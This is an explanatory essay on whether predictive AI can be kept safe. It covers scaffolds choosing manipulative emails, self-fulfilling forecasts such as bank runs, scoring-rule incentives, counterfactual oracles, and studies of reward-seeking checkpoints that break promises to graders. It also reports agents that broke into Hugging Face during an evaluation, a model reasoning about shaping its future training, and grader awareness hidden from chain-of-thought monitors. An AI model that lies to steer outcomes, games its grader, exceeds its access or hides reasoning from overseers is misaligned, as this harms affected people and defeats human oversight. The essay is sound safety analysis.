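Some critics argue that a competitive system has to act, by gathering information and running experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can take these actions while the Predictor only answers questions. They require every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. They accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and leave the safety case for such agents to future work.

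For the strike forecaster, the scaffold could be very short:

1. A language model drafts twenty emails to the official.
2. For each one, the Predictor estimates how uncertain the forecast would be after the email and any reply.
3. The program sends the email that leaves the least uncertainty.

If one of the drafts contains the lie about the factory closing, the program will send it, because an expected loss of 0.20 is lower than 0.50. The danger now lies in the third step rather than in the network's weights. It exists even though nobody has trained any part of this system to manipulate people and anyone can read the program.

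That is an improvement because an auditor can find and fix the fault. Before sending an email, the program could use the Predictor to estimate the probability of a strike with and without the email, and block the email if the estimates differ by more than one percentage point. The lie raises the probability from 50% to 95%, so the program would block it. An email asking a plain question would probably pass. This check depends on honest forecasts of an email's effects, which LawZero's design is meant to provide. It would be much less useful if the forecasts came from a model with a stake in the result.

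The check also covers only the effects that somebody thought to ask about. An email that left the chance of a strike unchanged but led to the official losing their job would pass. Small effects can also add up, so Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total risk budget for a limited period and dividing it among the system's outputs.

Another approach is to make fewer calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should use an external tool only when its own reasoning can't reliably settle the question. In one version of their rule, the agent estimates its chance of succeeding unaided and calls a tool only if that chance is below a threshold. They are mostly concerned with efficiency and with models that never improve because they delegate too much. As a safety measure, the rule would prevent many needless calls, but it would still allow the email, because the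 agent can't work out a union's private plans by reasoning. It would be safer to also rank tools by how much they can change the outside world, from sealed code and frozen archives to live search and messages to people.

Developers may soon replace the handwritten code in the third step with a trained component. They would have a commercial reason to do so if it picked more informative emails, and the most direct way to train it would be to send real emails and reward the ones that led to accurate forecasts. The component would then be an agent trained on the consequences of its actions, with access to everything the Predictor has learned about how people respond to messages. Even if the Predictor remained honest, its forecasts would help the agent choose the most effective lies.

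## Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor with no email or live search can affect the world, because people read its answers. If a newspaper publishes a forecast that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. This is called performative prediction, where announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event it describes. Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to reward honesty only if announcing the forecast doesn't change that chance. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still makes it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

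### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues asked where repeated retraining would settle, and whether the resulting model would have the lowest loss.

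Let D(θ) be the data that arise when people use model θ. Model θ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on D(θ) leaves it unchanged. Model θ is performatively optimal if its average loss on D(θ) is at least as low as any other model's average loss on the data that arise when people use that other model. The commenter who argued with Langosco relied on this distinction.

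A version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when a forecaster announces 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points. If the forecaster announces 70%, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where it matches the real chance. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83.3%. The coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time, so the forecast is almost seven points too high. Its expected squared error is still lower than that of the 75% forecast (0.183 versus 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

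Whether a developer wants a stable model or the performative optimum depends on the purpose. A lender may only want low losses, and so prefer the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed algorithms that seek it directly, because stable models can be far from it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce. If developers only want an AI to report what will happen, aiming for the optimum would train it to influence what happens, which they are trying to prevent.

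### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose depositors read a predictor's forecast of the chance of a run on their bank. If the forecast is 50% or less, most of them stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If the forecast is higher, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 99%.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
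| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Both 20% and 99% are fixed points, forecasts that are still correct after people have reacted to them. The score is much better at 99%, because a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A predictor that chooses the forecast that will score best therefore outputs 99% and causes the run. This requires no goal involving the bank or later questions, so a myopic predictor would do the same.

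Checking the forecasts against what happened would not reveal this. If the predictor did the same at a hundred banks, about 99 of them would have runs, and it would look extremely well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. To see the harm, people would have to ask what would have happened after a different announcement.

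Retraining wouldn't lead to the run if it started from a low forecast. If a predictor announces 20%, runs happen 20% of the time, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. Even training that rewarded influence could get stuck there if it moved in small steps, because the expected loss rises to 0.69 at an announcement of 50% before falling on the way to the other fixed point. To get from 20% to 99%, a predictor has to compare announcements that are far apart.

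### How reasoning could find the second fixed point

A reasoning predictor can make that comparison in a few lines of text. It can estimate how depositors would react to several possible announcements, find the ones that would still be correct after depositors reacted, and calculate the expected score of each. It could do this even if training had never rewarded it for influencing anything, because old newspapers contain plenty of evidence about how forecasts and rumours affect depositors.

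Most of this reasoning is legitimate. If people will read a forecast of a bank run, an accurate forecaster has to consider their reaction. Only the last step, choosing the announcement by its expected score, makes the predictor dangerous. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an event with two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score would announce 80%, while one that truthfully reports its estimates could announce either.

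They expect training to favour truthful reporting because it is simpler. Written reasoning weakens this argument, since a model that can already reason about anything doesn't need special machinery to work out which number will score best. Training on fixed data also can't distinguish reasoning about how probable an event is from reasoning about which number will score best, so it could reinforce either. The two produce different forecasts only when somebody acts on the forecast.

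A truthful predictor could also end up announcing 99%. Either 20% or 99% would be correct if announced, so its choice may depend on where its reasoning starts. If it first considers 60%, perhaps because it has just read an alarming article, it will conclude that announcing 60% would make a run almost certain and raise its forecast to 99%. If it starts from 30%, it will end at 20%. This is less worrying than a consistent preference for predictable disasters, but depositors would still lose their money in a run caused by the 99% forecast.

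Tools give a predictor another way to influence what it predicts. Rubi and Johannes distinguish maximising expected accuracy when the forecast is made from maximising accuracy in hindsight. Historical data can't separate the two, because the predictor can't act between the forecast and the outcome. A deployed system that can send messages can act in that interval, and if it maximises accuracy in hindsight, it will use the messages to make its earlier forecasts come true.

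### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence although nobody trained it to. It could do the kind of search just described, or generalise from historical data to a setting where forecasts affect outcomes. It could also come from a training process that doesn't use gradients, or undergo selection on top of gradient training, for instance through economic competition.

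In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the effect of selection. In their simplest experiment, a small predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each if guesses don't affect the numbers. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.25.

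Ordinary gradient training almost never found this trick. It compares each guess with the number drawn, and 0.5 is a worse guess than zero by that measure. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function was the same, but large populations often learned to guess above 0.5. Selection favors learners that are doing better now, including those that are doing better because they manipulated their environment earlier.

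The manipulation also appeared when selection took place after every round, so the fact that selection looks further ahead than a gradient step can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think selection can also exploit a correlation. A learner that manipulates now probably did so a moment ago, so it tends to be in an easier environment. They found something similar without selection in a game where a learner gains immediately by defecting but gains later by cooperating with its future self. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three out of five runs even though it was set to count only the immediate reward. Setting an algorithm to be myopic therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will be myopic.

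Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in these simple tests, because a different learner then benefited from each manipulation. Swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners can't learn to exploit the incentive.

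These were tiny networks in artificial settings, so the results establish a mechanism but give little evidence of how often language models would show it. The results also explain why LawZero's rule covers the choice among saved versions of a model, since keeping whichever one forecasts best after release is a slow form of population-based training. To look for the effect in a language model, researchers could describe the bank's depositors to it and ask for a forecast that the depositors will read, once before training it to forecast and once after. If its forecast rose from 20% to 99%, the training had probably taught it to seek a good score.

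### Scoring rules under influence

In the bank example, both candidate forecasts are honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that the best-scoring forecast usually isn't honest. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

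Under a smooth proper scoring rule, the penalty for a slight misreport grows with the square of the error, while the misreport's influence on the outcome grows only in proportion to the error. Halving the error cuts the penalty to a quarter but the influence only to a half. Starting from an honest forecast, a small enough exaggeration in the right direction therefore improves the predictor's expected score, because the more predictable outcome raises the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

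In their own bank-run example, the chance of a run responds more smoothly to the forecast, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes the real chance 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054. So a score-maximising predictor would cause a run and overstate its probability. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is equivalent to an error of about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

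For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the rule must reward accuracy very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues say it might mean paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly where the reward for accuracy is small. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no questions that includes audits.

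Hudson changes both the question the predictor is asked and the way its answer is scored. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a real risk of 20%, while any other forecast leads to a real risk of 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that leaves the patient without extra care.

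The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and give care whenever the forecasts show that it lowers the risk. But if the hospital scores only the forecast for the option it chooses, a single predictor can still gain by giving a false forecast. It can forecast a risk of 90% without care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds care and scores the predictor on the 90% forecast, which is accurate. That forecast has an expected log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for an accurate forecast of 20% with care. Othman and Sandholm showed earlier that, with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out such cases.

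Hudson proposes making two predictors compete, with each receiving its own score minus the other's. If one claims that the risk with care is 95%, the other can give the honest forecast of 20%. The hospital acts on the more favourable forecast and gives care. The dishonest predictor's log loss is then 2.41, and the honest one's is 0.50. A predictor no longer gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps both equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees that result, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

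Hudson tested the method on small networks that predicted outcomes for a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded predictors for steering the choice. With competition, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising, whereas without it accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, and the results stopped improving. In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of a model that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and more fully than just removing the reward for it. This gives some support to LawZero's insistence on training from scratch, since later training without that reward may not eliminate steering completely.

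The proofs assume that the predictors know the same facts and optimize only their score. Two copies of a model that shared a goal beyond the score could give the same deliberately false prediction. Each would then score zero, the same as two honest predictors. Competition therefore removes one reason to manipulate people but offers little protection against a model that has acquired another reason. Scoring forecasts on the results of decisions they influenced would also break LawZero's rule against feedback from released answers.

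### Predictors that ignore their own influence

Developers could try to build a consequence-blind predictor, one that doesn't take its own influence into account, instead of changing the incentive. Such a predictor may have detailed information about the computer it runs on and the people who read that computer's output, but it doesn't connect that output with the forecast it is choosing.

Such a predictor still has to assume something about what depositors will read. Rubi and Johannes describe two possibilities. It could predict a copy of itself, which predicts another copy, and so on until the forecasts agree at a fixed point that nobody selected for any purpose. Or it could replace its own forecast with a rough guess about what such a system would forecast. If it assumes a 90% chance that the published forecast will be low, it gets 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 99%, or about 28%. The real chance after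 this announcement is 20%, so the forecast is somewhat too high, but this method gives only one answer, and that answer doesn't cause a panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. To train one, developers hide a small random share of the answers until the outcome is known, and they update the system only on those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show why this removes the incentive to influence the outcome through the answer. The reward depends only on what happens when the answer stays hidden, so the effects of a published answer can't raise it. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, points out that the method also works without a reward, using an ordinary sequence predictor.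 Developers mark the hidden cases in its history with a special symbol and always ask it to continue the sequence as if that symbol had just appeared.

Counterfactual answers are especially good for warnings. In the hospital, the answer would be 90%, the patient would get extra care, and the forecast would turn out wrong because it prompted that care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where people hope that making the prediction will help stop it from coming true. The method is less suitable for questions about what will happen after publication, such as how a market will respond to the forecast.

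Training only on hidden predictions is also slow and expensive, since developers have to wait for outcomes and can't learn from the other cases. People who badly want an answer may also rephrase the question when the first answer is hidden. The outcome then depends on the second answer, so the hidden case is no longer free of the predictor's influence. A reasoning predictor with live tools may also send emails while preparing its answer. Hiding the final answer doesn't undo those emails, so developers would have to keep the intermediate steps from affecting the outside world too.

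Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much information an answer can contain, which makes elaborate persuasion difficult. It wouldn't prevent the bank run, because a single number is enough to cause one.

### Several counterfactual oracles

Fixed points can return when there is more than one counterfactual oracle. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and depositors panic if either paper prints a chance of a bank run above 50%. If the second paper prints 99% while the first hides its oracle's answer, a run follows 99% of the time, and the first oracle correctly learns to predict 99%. The second oracle learns the same when its answer is hidden and the first paper prints 99%. The two forecasts therefore sustain each other, even though each oracle predicts what happens when its own answer is hidden.

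Two oracles that both say 20% are equally stable, and neither gains by moving the pair to 99%. So the pair doesn't favour the disaster as the score-maximiser does, though it could still drift there. Rubi and Johannes describe a process in which each oracle predicts the result of the other's forecast and the other responds, until they reach a fixed point or run out of computing power. Their example is OpenAI and DeepMind forecasting semiconductor prices. The companies could avoid the problem by hiding all their answers at the same moments, but they would have to coordinate with a competitor to do so.

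A single oracle can have the same problem if it predicts a world where it doesn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle and ask it. Developers could specify a world where nobody can build oracles, but that world might be too different from ours for forecasts about it to help, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it.

Rubi and Johannes are somewhat more hopeful about myopic predictors, which might be safe enough if the fixed points are mostly harmless. People usually won't act on a forecast that says acting will hurt them, so self-fulfilling forecasts should tend to look good to their readers. Bank runs are an exception, because it is sensible for each depositor to withdraw once the others are doing so. Myopia could also fail if a predictor treated its own choice as evidence about what its copies do. It might then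 accept a worse score now because this would indicate that its copies were doing the same to help it.

### Letting audited code choose

Bengio and colleagues don't want the Predictor to ignore its influence. They want it to forecast that influence honestly and leave the choice of what to release to the scaffold. Because they treat a released forecast as an intervention, the Predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of a run if the system releases a forecast of q?", partly from small artificial examples that developers add to the data. A forecast q is consistent if

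q = Q(run | do(release q)),

meaning that the Predictor would still give the same probability after accounting for the release.

For the bank, the scaffold could try every whole percentage from 1 to 99. The Predictor would give 20% if the released forecast were 50% or lower and 99% if it were higher, so the scaffold would find both fixed points. It must then choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold releases 20%. An auditor can read this preference in a few lines of code, which is clearly better than leaving it to a trained network.

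The criteria can still go wrong without anyone intending it. If no consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can release one that comes close to minimising the inconsistency. In Hudson's hospital, releasing 70% leads to an actual risk of 90%, a gap of 20 points, while releasing 71% leads to a risk of 20%, a gap of 51 points. The rule therefore picks 70% and the patient gets no extra care, the same outcome a score-maximising predictor would have produced. The guardrail might not block this, because it compares releasing the forecast with releasing none, and without a forecast the hospital might not give extra care either. If someone notices that the original question was a bad one, the designers could avoid the problem by asking for the risk with and without care. LawZero's Predictor has no incentive to misreport those risks, since it isn't scored on what the hospital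 does.

Withholding a forecast isn't always safe either. If a system that normally publishes forecasts for every bank withholds one, depositors may infer that the bank is in trouble. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that other settings need separate treatment.

It is harder to decide who sets the aim when people disagree about which future is better. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that a forecast of 55% for either of two candidates would come true. If both forecasts also fit the past data equally well and had the same prior probability, LawZero's training rule would forbid favouring a Predictor for bringing about one result rather than the other. The scaffold would then select the forecast, so whoever wrote its criteria would help decide the election.

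Rubi and Johannes described this difficulty in 2023. They wrote that asking an oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity raises much the same problem as giving goals to an agent, a problem oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people. They concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but say the one they rely on can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is more reassuring for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to prevent, than for an election, where people disagree about which outcome is better.

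The scaffold could avoid choosing by publishing the whole range of consistent forecasts, or by picking one at random. A range is probably better for the election, where "either candidate could win" is true and fairly harmless. For the bank, publishing "between 20% and 99%" might start the run. Someone at the company would have to decide which policy to use for each question. LawZero's theorem doesn't constrain that decision unless the outcome in dispute is on the list of harms.

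## What today's reasoning models show

Today's reasoning models are poor evidence about AI trained only to predict, because prediction was just the first stage of their training. Bengio divides the later stages into three kinds of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. One trains a model to write a private chain of thought that leads to correct answers on problems with checkable answers. Another trains it to complete tasks by using software and interacting with people. The third rewards answers that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

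If a model trained this way pursues a goal nobody gave it, the goal could come from the text it learned to predict, from any of these rewards, or from the reasoning ability that the rewards helped build. Researchers can start to separate these causes by comparing versions of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

### Testing whose preferences a model follows

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each of a model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

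The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by giving models false beliefs:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model to predict these documents, and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped.
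4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when the team tried it, and wrote the code the user wanted.

The second authority is necessary because models infer one authority's wishes from another's. In early trials, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share it. It can't assume that if the documents describe users as having the opposite taste.

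To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version served.

They then tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The first tests concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was much clearer in some than in others.

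Another test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
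|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy in any test it recognised as a test of honesty.

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests made the tendency much stronger. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat.

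The late o3 checkpoint was presumably also a better reasoner than the early one, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reward from the effect of ability. The style tests partly control for this. When the documents put users' preferences in conflict with the leadership's and didn't involve the grader, the model's leaning changed comparatively little over the run. There is no obvious reason why better reasoning alone would strengthen only the grader's influence.

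*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The study was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or been too weak, for the effect to show. Still, the result suggests that a model can go through this kind of training without becoming measurably more reward-seeking.

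The o3 run provides no baseline for a model trained only to predict, which is the more important gap for the question about predictors. Even the early checkpoint, where the figures were 40% and 24%, had already undergone some reinforcement learning.

### How unrewarded traits spread

o3 attends to its grader, though nobody set out to reward it for doing so. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses George Price's equation from evolutionary biology to explain how training can spread a trait that the reward isn't based on.

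Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The second term covers cases where the same answer gets a different trait score after the step. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. That leaves the covariance between the trait and the boost. After the step, each answer counts ω times as much as before, so the new average trait score is E[ωs]. Probabilities still add up to one, so the average of ω is 1, and E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance.

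For example, suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, so the overall success rate is 52%. If training multiplies each chain's probability in proportion to its success, the factor is 0.60/0.52, or 1.15, for chains that mention the grader and 0.96 for the others. The share that mention the grader rises from 20% to 23.1% in one step. This happens whether thinking about the grader causes success or is only correlated with it.

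Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer choices, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. Training rewarded only correct answers. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across runs from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, the models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The researchers estimated the equation from the probabilities of sampled answers before and after each update, and it closely matched the measured change.

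Soubki and colleagues describe the trait as a hitchhiker, but in this experiment it seems to have spread partly because it earned reward. A model that can't do the arithmetic is right 25% of the time if it guesses and 50% of the time if it copies a suggestion that is right half the time. Copying therefore earned more reward than guessing, although it was not part of the reward rule. Reward-seeking in o3 may have spread the same way, since thinking about a coding test's grader probably helps a model pass.

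The derivation holds for any training that changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, so it also applies to thoughts trained purely for prediction. There, the effect on a trait depends on how the trait covaries with accurate prediction. On fixed data, a tendency to steer events can't help a prediction come true, so its covariance with success should be close to zero unless it happens to accompany something useful. A habit of hunting for leaked answers would have a positive covariance whenever the data contain leaks.

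Developers could track such covariances during training to partly test LawZero's assumption that training doesn't make dangerous Predictors much more common than they are among random networks with the same loss. The test would be only partial because LawZero's factor C_bad compares whole networks, while Soubki and colleagues compare the outputs of a single network. Developers also can't measure the covariance of a trait that never appears in the sampled outputs, so they would miss a network that schemes only after release.

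### Why varied tasks may favour reward-seeking

The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explain why reward-seeking might spread further when training tasks are more varied. In the model, each attempt either reasons about what the grader will reward or relies on a habit specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to similar ones. With a single kind of task, reasoning about the grader takes over if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up.

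A tendency to seek reward can also benefit from practice on every kind of task in training. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are all on one kind of task, a habit specific to that task can get 10,000 rounds of practice. If they are split equally among 100 kinds, each specific habit gets at most 100 rounds, but a strategy that works on every kind can still get 10,000. In the post's simulations, the rarer the tendency to seek reward was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to become dominant. The relationship was close to a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales.

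The post's author accepts that the assumptions are unrealistic. In the model, for instance, reward-seeking is a single quantity, and getting better at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach to it. One commenter thought the model should include a penalty for extra skills. If knowing what the grader wants is useless without the skill to do the task, it might be better for training to keep improving the skill. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, carries over well between tasks too.

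Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers verified it on several reinforcement learning setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

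A general predictor learns from text about everything, so reasoning about the grader could spread widely, but only if it improves the score. Such reasoning helps only where the grader rewards something other than doing the task well. Under log loss on fixed facts, a predictor that knows the facts gains nothing from also knowing the scoring rule, so training should instead spread general strategies like checking base rates.

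That protection depends on getting the scoring right. The exact-match reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training favours naming the single most likely word, so a model that reasoned about the reward could score better on every subject than one that tried to convey its uncertainty. Reasoning about the reward could also help a model if the update rule turned a proper score into a reward for exaggeration. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities and, if the update rule preserves that incentive, may also remove most of what a reasoning predictor could gain by thinking about the score.

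### Two explanations for misbehaving agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn about the evaluation's scoring. We would expect this sort of behavior from reward-seeking models.

Bengio attributes the recent incidents to imitation combined with reinforcement learning. From imitation, the system picks up goals found in human writing. Reinforcement learning then trains it to predict the effects of its actions and choose actions that achieve some goal. Developers use rewards only to adjust the network during training, but the trained system still acts as if it will be rewarded. Bengio describes such a system as approximately searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and expects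 larger models with longer training to search better.

On this account, models flatter people because human raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve goals may protect itself without being asked, and training on human writing reinforces this tendency. Agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate. Bengio expects such behaviour to worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles on which they train the most advanced models. A predictor that never had outcome rewards, and learned to treat human text as claims rather than as behaviour to copy, would avoid both causes.

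Langosco's argument from inner choices suggests instead that any sufficiently good reasoner will treat finding out how its answers are judged as one more useful option. If so, reinforcement learning matters mainly because companies currently use it to produce capable reasoners, and a predictor that reasoned equally well would behave in much the same way.

Some of the evidence favours Bengio's explanation. The version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat was far more sensitive to the grader than the original, and there is no obvious reason that learning to cheat on tests would make a model a better reasoner. The content of the rewards also matters. OpenAI added to a model's reinforcement learning a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits, including concern for human welfare. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of evaluations,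 including tests of cheating and deception. If capable reasoning were enough to produce misconduct, changing a small part of the rewards should have made less difference.

Cheating doesn't simply rise with ability in recent models. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are more capable, are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

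However, a reward-seeking model would also stop cheating in tests if it came to believe that graders punish cheating. The late o3 checkpoint, the more reward-seeking of the two checkpoints, rarely broke its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. Lower rates of cheating are therefore good news about how models behave when observed, but they don't show whether a model has stopped caring about its grader or has learned what the grader dislikes. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits.

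Other evidence suggests that some ingredients of scheming can arise without reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its present actions might affect later training. Sometimes it considers that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. The model appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but a model with other goals could protect them by the same reasoning.

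This matters for one of Cohen and Hutter's replies to the worry about deception. They argued that a planner inside a predictor would have no reason to represent a world that continues after the present computation. A language model can get the idea of such a world from its training text, which includes many explanations of how developers train language models, and predicting that text well requires some understanding of it. GLM-5.3 has also had reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its transcripts whether a model trained only on text would apply the idea to itself.

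### Reasoning that nobody can read

Researchers found the reasoning in GLM-5.3 because the model wrote it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

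Wang and colleagues' result complicates efforts to make predictors safe by reading their reasoning, because pretraining is mostly prediction. A predictor may need fewer written steps as it improves, even if it is never rewarded for hiding them.

Højmark and colleagues collect several signs that models already reason about their graders without writing it down. The two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation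 of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

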